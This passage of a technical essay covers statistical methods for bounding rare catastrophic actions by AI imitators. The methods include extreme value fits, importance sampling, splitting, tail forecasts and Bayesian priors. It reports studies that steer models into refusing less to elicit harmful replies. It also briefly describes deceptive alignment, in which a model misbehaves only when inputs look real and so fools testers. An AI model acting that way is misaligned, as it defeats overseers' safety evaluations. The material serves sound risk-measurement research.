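A negative ξ gives the fitted tail an endpoint, but an endpoint short of the catastrophe does not prove safety. At junction C, the pooled fit had a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a σ of 0.42 and a ξ of −0.33, so its tail ends about 1.27 seconds past the threshold, 0.2 seconds short of a collision. A crash is impossible under this fit, yet the police recorded two there in three years. The endpoint is only an estimate, and a small change in ξ can move it past the catastrophe or remove it.

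The tail can also change shape beyond the data. Suppose an alarm sounds when an irreplaceable file is five minutes from erasure, and no recorded shift came closer than six minutes. Whether such a file is lost then depends on whether anyone hears the alarm. A company with a working alarm and a company with a broken one could have identical near misses, and therefore the same fitted tail, which would be far too optimistic for the company with the broken alarm.

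Some catastrophes have no near misses. An administrator who wipes a disk out of malice doesn't restore it with four minutes left. An administrator who misreads an instruction and believes she was told to delete the database doesn't either, since she sees nothing to correct. Their other shifts may be faultless. Beth's clean records contain the same severity scores as Anna's, so we can't tell the two apart from the scores either.

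Traffic researchers meet this problem in a milder form. They can add a measure for a type of crash their methods miss, but only once they have thought of its cause. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that extreme value methods extrapolate from the most severe conflicts that occurred, so states that are not conflicts never enter the tail. It proposes a separate measure for one such state, in which a driver speeds up towards the car in front during ordinary following. A score based on gaps between vehicles likewise misses a single car running off the road. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), one recent model of crash risk along city corridors has added near misses between vehicles and roadside infrastructure.

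The opposite mistake is to count near misses that rarely lead to harm. At the Indiana junction with the queues, cars crept across one another's paths at low speed, producing many gaps of about a second. A one-second gap behind a driver who runs a red light is far more dangerous, but the fit treated both kinds alike and predicted 387 crashes when there were seven. At another site, rain may have caused an underestimate. Drivers left longer gaps during a wet afternoon, and the model predicted no crashes over four years.

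### What the diagnostics can detect

The usual check on a fit is a quantile plot, which compares the observed scores with those the fitted formula would produce. Songchitruksa and Tarko warn that such plots assess the fit only within the observed range, and that checking the extrapolation itself is often impossible. At their queue junction, for example, allowing for changes in traffic significantly improved the fit, but the prediction was still about 55 times too high.

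| Possible failure | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The threshold is too low | Average-excess plot; drift in ξ as the threshold rises |
| The formula doesn't match the near misses | Quantile plot |
| There are too few near misses | Interval for the catastrophe probability, with ξ free to vary; separate fits to parts of the record |
| Near misses have different causes | Sorting them by cause and fitting each group |
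| Conditions during recording were unusual | Comparing weather, workload or staffing with the deployment |
| The tail bends beyond the largest score | Accident counts from comparable workplaces |
| A catastrophe has no near misses | No check on the scores; only knowledge of other causes |

An analyst can also test modest extrapolation by fitting the model to 1,000 shifts and predicting the worst scores in the other 9,000. Success would support extrapolating by a factor of nine. Going from 10,000 demonstrations to a billion runs requires extrapolating by a factor of 100,000, and the test would not detect any bend in the tail between those two scales.

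Accident counts are the strongest check on the list, and road safety has them because crashes are common. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is nothing to compare the prediction with. A company can still use the method to find and fix the kinds of shift that come closest to disaster, without trusting the rate it estimates.

### Whose rate the fit describes

A tail fitted to the administrators' scores estimates h but not g, even if the imitator reproduces their ordinary work closely. Anna restores a deleted file because she remembers what was in it. An imitator could learn to delete files at the same rate as she does without learning to notice when it has deleted the wrong one. Its scores would then reach 0, while hers go no higher than −4.

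To estimate g, the company has to run the imitator under conditions like those of the deployment, score the runs on the same scale, and fit a tail to the scores. Jones and colleagues apply extreme value theory to a language model's own output probabilities, but nobody can observe such probabilities in a human demonstrator. Extrapolating from scored runs still requires the assumptions about smoothness and causes, which now apply to the imitator, whose mistakes may not resemble a person's.

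The Leeds simulations show how badly extrapolation from near misses can fail. Liu and colleagues used the imitator's near misses to estimate the human crash rate, and at junction D they got 4.25 crashes a year, against a police figure of 2.67. The imitator itself crashed 27 times in five simulated hours, a rate of 47,304 a year. Liu and colleagues attribute its high crash rate to the scarcity of crashes in the training data, from which it had learned how people get into and out of near misses but not how they crash. As an estimate of g at that junction, the near-miss prediction was too low by a factor of about 11,000.

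## Measuring the trained imitator's own rare actions

Once a company has trained an imitator, engineers can restore a copy of the server to its state on one particular night and run the imitator from there a million times, with fresh random numbers each time. The rule of three still applies to a clean set of runs, but n now depends on the computing budget instead of the number of recorded shifts. If each run lasts one second, the three million clean runs needed to bound g at one in a million take 35 days on one machine or 50 minutes on 1,000 machines. Bounding g at one in a billion would take 35 days on 1,000 machines.

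The company can also use the imitator's probabilities to calculate how likely a specific output is, without ever seeing the imitator produce it. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output. If the four tokens of a deletion command have probabilities of 0.001, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the imitator issues that exact command once in a million attempts on average.

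An imitator could delete a database in many different ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible outputs of two tokens and about 10⁶⁰¹ of 128 tokens, so nobody can find all the catastrophic ones and add up their probabilities. For a fixed input, that sum is the probability that the model produces the behaviour in question, which Jones and colleagues call an elicitation probability. If each run consists of one input and one output, g is the average elicitation probability over the inputs that arrive in deployment.

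Estimating an elicitation probability by plain sampling takes about 100 events for a relative standard error of 10%. At a probability of one in a million, that means about 100 million runs for a single input. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting, two older techniques for rare events, can greatly reduce this number.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a different model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. For one fixed input, let P(x) be the probability that the imitator produces output x, and let c(x) be 1 if the judge calls x catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability p is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all outputs. The engineer chooses a second distribution Q, the proposal, draws k outputs x₁, …, x_k from it, and calculates

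estimate = (1/k) × [c(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + c(x_k)P(x_k)/Q(x_k)].

Each output x is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), so an output that the proposal produces 1,000 times as often as the imitator counts for one-thousandth. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its expected value is exactly p. When Q generates the output, the expected value of one term is the sum of Q(x) × c(x)P(x)/Q(x) over all outputs. Q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of c(x)P(x), which is p. The cancellation works only if Q gives a positive probability to every catastrophic output that the imitator can produce.

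Suppose the imitator deletes the database once in a million attempts, always by the same direct command, and the proposal issues this command half the time. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Among 1,000 outputs from the proposal, about 500 will be deletions, and the estimate will be close to one in a million with a relative standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need a billion runs to reach the same precision.

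The ideal proposal would produce only catastrophic outputs, in the same proportions as the imitator does. Every weight would then equal p, and a single draw would give the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, so engineers approximate it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build theirs from the model under test by shifting its internal activations so that it refuses less often. A larger shift yields more harmful outputs but makes the proposal less like the original model, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. They therefore try a range of settings on a tenth of the inputs, use a preliminary round of importance sampling to estimate which comes closest to the ideal proposal, and keep that one.

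### When the proposal misses half the danger

Now suppose the imitator also writes, once in a million attempts, a clean-up script that deletes the database as a side effect. The true elicitation probability is then two in a million. The engineer designed the proposal with the direct command in mind, and the proposal writes the faulty script no more often than the imitator does.

| Route to deletion | Probability under the imitator | Probability under the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 draws |
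|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | 0.000002 | 500 |
| Clean-up script | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 | 0.001 |

In 99.9% of cases, the 1,000 draws contain no faulty script. The engineer then gets an estimate of about one in a million, half the true value, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers will almost certainly give about the same answer. About once in 1,000 repetitions, a faulty script turns up, and because its weight is 1, it adds 1/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 500 times too high. The average over all repetitions is exactly two in a million, so the estimator is unbiased even though nearly every estimate is too low.

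The sample can't show whether the missing share is 50% or 99%. Angell and colleagues blend the altered model with the original so that every possible output has a positive probability under the proposal. This satisfies the condition for unbiasedness, but as in the clean-up script example, an output's probability may still be so small that 1,000 draws are unlikely to include it. If 100 of the 1,000 draws came from the unaltered imitator, the rule of three would bound the probability of any route that only those draws could find at about 3%. The company still has to pay for ordinary runs to rule out catastrophes that the proposal's designer didn't anticipate.

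### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a severity score, such as the minutes left before a deleted file is permanently erased, and a series of levels ending in the catastrophe. The probability of reaching the last level is the probability of reaching the first, times the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on. If there are six levels, a tenth of all runs reach the first, and a tenth of the runs at each level reach the next, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

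The engineer starts 1,000 runs and finds the score that the worst 100 reached. She replaces the other 900 with copies of the worst 100 and lets the copies continue with fresh random numbers. She repeats this until some runs reach the catastrophe, then multiplies the shares that survived each round. If the rounds are independent, six rounds of 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need over 18 million runs to match that. The method produces catastrophes and counts them, so unlike a fitted tail, it doesn't extrapolate beyond the worst run.

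The copies have to diverge before the next round, or 1,000 runs may be mostly repeats of a few ancestors. The score also has to rise as a run approaches the catastrophe. If an imitator deletes the database without warning in the middle of an ordinary shift, there are no intermediate levels to measure, just as there were no near misses before Beth's lapses. But an imitator has internal scores for its possible actions, and these may show that deletion was nearly chosen even on a shift where it behaved perfectly.

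### Tests on small transformers

To test such methods, researchers need events that are rare enough to be hard to estimate but common enough to count by brute force. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The models were trained only to predict text and code, so they were strictly imitators. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model's top choice for the next token on a random input was one particular word or symbol. All the randomness came from the inputs, which were drawn from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order.

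They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe to find the true probabilities and chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could then make only 65,536 model calls. Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the target. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), used the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This pairing is valid only if the two parts are independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

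Importance sampling had lower error than QLD. Before scoring, however, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a company assessing a real imitator doesn't have. They did this partly because many estimates were exactly zero, where their measure of error is infinite. Wu and Hilton also give a theoretical example that favours QLD's approach. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but it's easy to estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

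Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They dropped the adjustment, corrected a bug in the QLD code, and added a splitting method that works on activations. The method fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, draws 2,000 points, and repeatedly keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. At that rate, reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds. They introduced an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. The table gives average errors under two settings. With equal penalties, an estimate ten times too low is penalized as much as one ten times too high, and with the heavier penalty, the underestimate is penalized almost five times as much.

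| Method | 1 layer, equal penalties | 4 layers, equal penalties | 1 layer, heavier penalty | 4 layers, heavier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, tokens varied independently | 225 | 707 | 83,800 | 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, tokens varied jointly | 456 | 380 | 312,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 47 | 8 | 857 |
| Splitting | 17 | 28 | 670 | 4,547 |

Both forms of importance sampling now came last, because for the rarest tokens they often found no triggering input and returned zero. Splitting did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, except for a near tie with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did best when underestimates were penalised more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on how serious each error is relative to the other. For an audit of catastrophic risk, they suggest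 penalising underestimates more heavily still.

QLD tends to overestimate, but it isn't a safe upper bound. Under the heavier penalty, even the largest possible overestimate of a one-in-a-billion event gives an error of only about 20. On the hexadecimal inputs, QLD's average error was about 6,700 for the four-layer model and 14,600 for the two-layer model, which only severe underestimates could produce.

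Splitting's lead over QLD is also less certain than it looks in the table. A probability of 10⁻⁹ in this benchmark rests on about four events, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the targets with the fewest events, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently under equal penalties, though it still did under settings that weight the rarest targets more heavily. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long.

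For a company assessing an imitator, their most useful result is that close agreement between repeated runs is no evidence that an estimate is right, as in the example of the clean-up script. They ran splitting and QLD five times on each of 264 targets. The runs for a given target typically agreed to within about 25%, but the errors varied between targets by factors of up to about 1,000.

The splitting method's worst errors seem to come from the distribution it fits to the activations. On 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, a distribution with very heavy tails gave no estimates 1,000 times too low, while the default setting gave one and a normal distribution gave 11. The usual checks on the sampling process showed no problems, even in runs with severe underestimates. As with near misses, the estimate depends on the shape of a tail that the ordinary data barely determine. Parulekar and Liu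 say that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety, and that nobody has tested it on models of modern size.

### Tests on chat models

Angell and colleagues studied larger models and full replies instead of single tokens. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, 10,000 times each to each of five open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. A separate language model judged the replies. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its most probable reply, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random replies per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Across the five models, the share ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% for the most probable reply and from 17.9% to 99.5% over 10,000 random replies.

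Some of this increase may be due to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 on average has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Someone would need to read the flagged replies to establish how many were harmful.

They then estimated the same elicitation probabilities by importance sampling, using 1,000 replies per request from the altered models. Most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Overall, they report matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about one in 10,000. Importance sampling also did at least as well as ordinary sampling for flattery and invented facts on ordinary questions, with the greatest advantage where the behaviour was rarest.

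The comparison can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. One harmful reply in 10,000 is consistent with a true probability anywhere from about 2.5 to 557 in a million. The comparison also leaves out requests that drew no harmful replies, which were 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, the model that refused most reliably. Yet some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. Ten thousand ordinary replies can't show whether such an estimate is correct or is too low because the proposal missed the harmful replies that contribute most to the true probability.

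That lowest estimate was for a request to Microsoft's Phi-4. When a language model reworded the request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective, the estimate for the riskiest version was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Part of the gap may be error in the lower figure, but the estimates for other requests also shifted by several orders of magnitude. We therefore learn little about g by precisely measuring one input's elicitation probability.

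So far the method covers only single replies. A server administrator's shift is a long exchange with a machine, and Angell and colleagues propose handling such exchanges by simulating the other side. The weight is then a product of ratios, one per step. If each ratio varies independently by about 10%, the product over 200 steps varies by a factor of about four in either direction, so the company would need more samples or a proposal closer to the original.

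The results are evidence about importance sampling, but they don't show how often a pure imitator of careful people would act catastrophically, because all five models had further training after they learned to imitate text. An imitator that never learned to refuse might have much higher elicitation probabilities, or its dangerous outputs might take forms that this kind of proposal distribution misses.

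### Forecasting the risk from untested inputs

A developer who can measure elicitation probabilities perfectly can still test only a small fraction of the inputs that will arrive in deployment. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the rest by measuring the elicitation probability of each input in a small test set and extrapolating from the highest ones. They use extreme value theory, with the elicitation probability in place of a severity score.

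They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 inputs. Fitting a straight line assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to a shape parameter ξ of zero.

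For example, suppose one in 100 inputs in a test set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 inputs is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about 1.7%. An input that seems harmless in testing can therefore indicate that a larger set will contain much worse ones.

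For their main test, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each sample, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means that a forecast is off by a factor of ten.

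| Quantity forecast | Extrapolation from the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs above a set elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 inputs | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method's forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates give developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but a single forecast can be badly wrong. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

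Most of these tests tracked the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That probability can be calculated in a single pass, but it excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions.

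Two of the four models in the main test were base models, trained only to predict text. They are the closest to pure imitators among the large models in these experiments, but the averages combine them with models that had further training.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, because checking forecasts for billions of inputs would take too much computation. They warn that using ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which inputs happen to be in the test set, that a small set may not reach the extreme tail, and that the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates. They also assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same source, but real adversaries adapt.

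Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates and used them to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen inputs. They tested a random 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and treated the other 70% as unseen. The predictions were accurate, but this task was easier because the unseen group was little more than twice as large as the test group. The random split also meant that the unseen group consisted largely of new wordings of requests that were in the test group.

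The number of demonstrations again limits what the company can certify. Suppose the company takes the opening situation from each of 10,000 recorded shifts and establishes, without error, that the imitator's elicitation probability is zero in every one. By the rule of three, the imitator could still always delete the database in up to about three in 10,000 situations, so the 95% bound on g is three in 10,000. More computing adds runs from the same 10,000 situations but no new situations. A simulator can generate new ones, but if its designers built it from the same records, it may never produce a failed backup.

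### Guaranteed bounds and estimates

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for offering only estimates. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, they calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the elicitation probability for one fixed input. They treat the model's possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, and add up the probabilities of the harmful outputs they find. If the search finds three deletion commands with probabilities of 40, 10 and 5 in a billion, the elicitation probability is at least 55 in a billion. If the search misses other harmful outputs, the bound is still valid but less informative.

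Their upper bound is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit from random samples, so it holds only at a stated confidence. In one experiment with a small Llama model, the search gave a lower bound of 4.25 in ten million on the probability of a harmful reply. Plain sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful replies and gave an upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The upper bound was so high because the budget of 1,000 tokens allowed only about 70 complete replies. It would fall in inverse proportion to the number of replies sampled.

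To be certain that the elicitation probability is no more than one in a million, the engineer would have to find harmless outputs with a combined probability of at least 99.9999%. This is infeasible for free text, where the probability is spread over too many outputs to check. But if the imitator must choose from a menu of 1,000 commands, the engineer can read all 1,000 probabilities and add up those of the catastrophic commands, which gives the exact elicitation probability for each situation tested.

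| Result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Sum over catastrophic outputs already found | A certain lower bound for one input |
| Sum over a complete menu of actions | The exact elicitation probability for one input |
| Upper bound from ordinary runs | Valid at the stated confidence for the conditions sampled |
| Importance sampling | Correct on average, but may be far too low with no warning |
| Splitting on activations | Depends on the distribution fitted to the activations |
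| Forecast from the ten highest scores | None beyond the assumed shape of the tail |

Nazeri and colleagues describe their method as safety certification, but a lower bound can only show that a model is unsafe. The certainty also depends on the judge, which in several of their experiments was a list of forbidden words. In those experiments, the bound strictly applies to the probability of those words, not of harm. They also assume that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. A reply that quotes a dangerous command and then warns against it would break this assumption.

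### The judge and the test conditions

False alarms can greatly inflate an estimate of a very small probability. In the first importance sampling example, the proposal issues the deletion command half the time and behaves normally the other half. Its normal outputs have a weight of about 2 because the imitator produces them twice as often. If the judge wrongly flags one normal output among 1,000 draws, the estimate rises by 2/1,000, which is 2,000 times the true elicitation probability. The engineer can easily check flagged outputs with large weights by hand. Catastrophes that the judge misses are harder to correct because they never enter the sum. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might produce harm that evades detection.

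The measurement must also use the same settings as the deployment, including the temperature, which controls how often a language model chooses less likely tokens. In the same Llama experiment, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the guaranteed lower bound from about four in ten million to about four in 10¹⁹. The true probability may not have fallen as far, but a measurement at one temperature can't be used to infer the risk at another.

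Finally, a model might behave differently when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only if it is. Such an imitator might delete databases only when the customer records look real. Its elicitation probabilities on artificial records would be accurate and close to zero, however many runs the company did. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, even if tiny, to anything the model could meet in deployment. But the probability to be measured then becomes tiny too. If realistic inputs make up one-millionth of the broad distribution, and the imitator deletes the database on one in 1,000 of them, the estimator has to estimate a probability of one in a billion. At that level, even the best methods in Parulekar and Liu's tests on small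 transformers were sometimes wrong by several orders of magnitude.

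## What prior beliefs add to a clean record

After 10,000 clean shifts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 catastrophes per million shifts. Most people at the company would believe that its administrators are far safer than that, and Bayes' rule combines this belief with the record to give a probability that h is low. That probability can be much more reassuring than 3/n, but it isn't a certificate, because nothing limits how often it is wrong if the belief is wrong.

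### Updating on zero events

A prior distribution spreads probability over the possible values of h before anyone looks at the record. Analysts often use a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

h^(a−1) × (1 − h)^(b−1).

A Beta(a, b) prior on h, the probability of a catastrophe in a shift, has mean a/(a + b). It is roughly equivalent to having already seen a + b shifts, a of which had catastrophes. A clean record of n shifts has probability (1 − h)^n, so updating on it adds n to b and leaves a unchanged. The mean falls to a/(a + b + n).

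If a and b are both 1, the density is flat, and the mean after n clean shifts is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, and it gives the same figure as Laplace smoothing. To find the probability that the next m shifts are clean too, we average (1 − h)^m over the updated distribution. With a flat prior, this is 1/(n + m + 1) divided by 1/(n + 1), or

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m equals n, the result is just over one-half. After 10,000 clean shifts, there is therefore about an even chance that another 10,000 will be clean, and a one in 100,000 chance that a perfect copy would complete a billion runs without a catastrophe.

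Laplace applied his rule to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what makes it rise. A flat prior likewise leaves out what we know about administrators. Before any evidence, it gives a 50% chance that an administrator causes a catastrophe on more than half of her shifts.

Other priors meant to express ignorance set a and b to equal values below 1. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out that these priors give different results when there are no events. The table shows the differences for 10,000 clean shifts, in catastrophes per million.

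| Value of a and b | Updated mean | Updated 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 192 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58 |

Both figures approach zero as *a* approaches zero. The record contains no catastrophes, so the updated mean is almost proportional to the number of imaginary catastrophes the analyst started with.

### The case for an informed prior

Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, 12 times that of the old one.

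They suppose a doctor expects the new agent to carry the same risk as the old one, 0.15%, and is 95% sure the risk is below 0.75%. A beta distribution with a = 0.042 and b = 27.96 fits both beliefs. After the 167 patients, its mean is 0.022% and its 95% upper limit is 0.11%. When they keep the prior mean at 0.15% and vary the prior's weight from one imaginary patient to 5,000, the upper limit never exceeds 0.4%.

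They also show how a cautious bound can mislead. A screening programme had correctly cleared about 13,000 newborns of a rare metabolic disorder when Smith's daughter became the first to test positive. If the false-positive rate is the rule-of-three bound, 3/13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is under 2%. With a prior informed by medical experts, it is 5.3%. An engineer who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for her log screen could dismiss its first real alarm for the same reason.

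The fitted curve in the contrast-agent example includes many assumptions beyond the two beliefs the doctor stated, a weakness that matters more at very low rates. Before any patient has received the agent, the curve gives about a two-in-three chance that the risk is below one in a million. A prior with a 95% chance of a 0.116% risk and a 5% chance of a 0.8% risk would match the same two beliefs, but after 167 clean patients its mean is 0.13%, about six times the fitted curve's mean.

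### Belief in a rate of exactly zero

Any beta prior assigns zero probability to h being exactly zero, and a clean record cannot raise that probability. An analyst who thinks some demonstrators would never act catastrophically has to assign a positive prior probability to h = 0.

Suppose the company starts with a 50% probability that h is zero. Let L be the average probability of a clean record over the other 50%. After a clean record, the probability that h is zero is 1/(1 + L). The table uses 10,000 clean shifts, and its last column assumes that the imitator is a perfect copy.

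| Where the other 50% lies | L | Updated probability that h is zero | Chance of a catastrophe in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all rates | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| At one in 10,000 | 0.37 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| At one in a million | 0.99 | 50.25% | 49.75% |

All three analysts started with a 50% chance that the administrator is perfectly safe and read the same logs, but their risk estimates differ by a factor of up to about 5,000. The even spread gives the lowest estimate because it puts nearly all its weight on rates so high that 10,000 clean shifts rule them out. Only a millionth of its weight is on rates below one in a million, where the rate of a dangerous but careful-looking administrator would fall.

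### Lessons from life-critical software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors have argued about such low rates for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its first failure would take about ten billion hours on average, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

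Some engineers hoped to avoid this by having three teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

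Butler and Finelli show how a long test can fail to expose such an assumption as false. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would probably reveal no shared failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a rate of three failures per ten billion hours, which is over 300 times too low. Their argument concerns independence, but it applies to any prior that supplies most of the confidence. Even if experiments can refute such a prior at moderate failure rates, they can't confirm it at very low ones.

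Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that such low rates are a reasonable requirement. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They doubt anyone can show that complex software meets this standard. They think that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet it.

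A good history of fixing faults is also weaker evidence than it seems. In one system, after 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate at that point. Each improvement took longer because the common faults had already been fixed. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

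These objections don't refute Winkler and colleagues. The doctor's prior came from an agent that had caused enough reactions for researchers to measure its risk. An equally sound prior for a rate of one in a billion would require a comparable system with billions of recorded trials.

### Using the worst prior that fits

In 2011, Bishop and colleagues proposed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors who can't defend a full prior. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend. The calculation then uses the prior that gives her claim the least support among all those consistent with those beliefs.

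Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a reactor's protection system. The assessor is 70% confident that its software has no faults, and it has passed 100,000 tests. She wants a failure rate u such that she can be 99% confident that the true rate is no higher. The worst place for the remaining 30% of her prior is just above u. There it counts against her claim, and any higher rate would make the clean tests less likely. If the tests are independent, her updated confidence is

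0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − u)^100,000).

Setting this to 0.99 gives a u of about 37 per million. The ordinary 99% bound with no prior is 46 per million, so being 70% confident that the rate is zero lowers the figure by only a fifth. If the assessor is instead 70% confident that the rate is at most ten per million, u is 47 per million.

The same formula applies to the company's 10,000 clean shifts. The table gives the rate that the company can rule out with 95% confidence.

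| Prior confidence that h is zero | Conservative 95% limit, per million shifts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 294 |
| 70% | 210 |
| 90% | 75 |
| 94% | 19 |
| 95% | 0 |

A 50% belief that h is zero barely improves on the rule of three. To reach a limit of one per million, the company would have to be 94.95% confident that h is zero before reading any logs, and at 95% it would not need the logs.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. They assume independent demands and allow any number of stated beliefs and past failures. For a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands without failure, a flat prior requires 4,602 clean demands. They then keep only the flat prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in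 a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or above one in 10,000. The worst prior that matches those three probabilities requires 46,861 clean demands, so the exact shape of the flat prior had reduced the requirement by about 42,000. They also acknowledge that for very high reliability, the stated beliefs must strongly influence the result.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

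The results so far assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Besides the overall failure rate, their model has a second unknown, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the overall failure rate, the tests are independent. If it is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

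They prove that if the assessor's prior for the failure rate is continuous and she gives any probability to positively correlated tests, her worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero as clean tests accumulate. They illustrate this with three assessors who start out between 60% and 83% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 and give a 5% chance to positive correlation. Each assessor's confidence rises at first and then declines.

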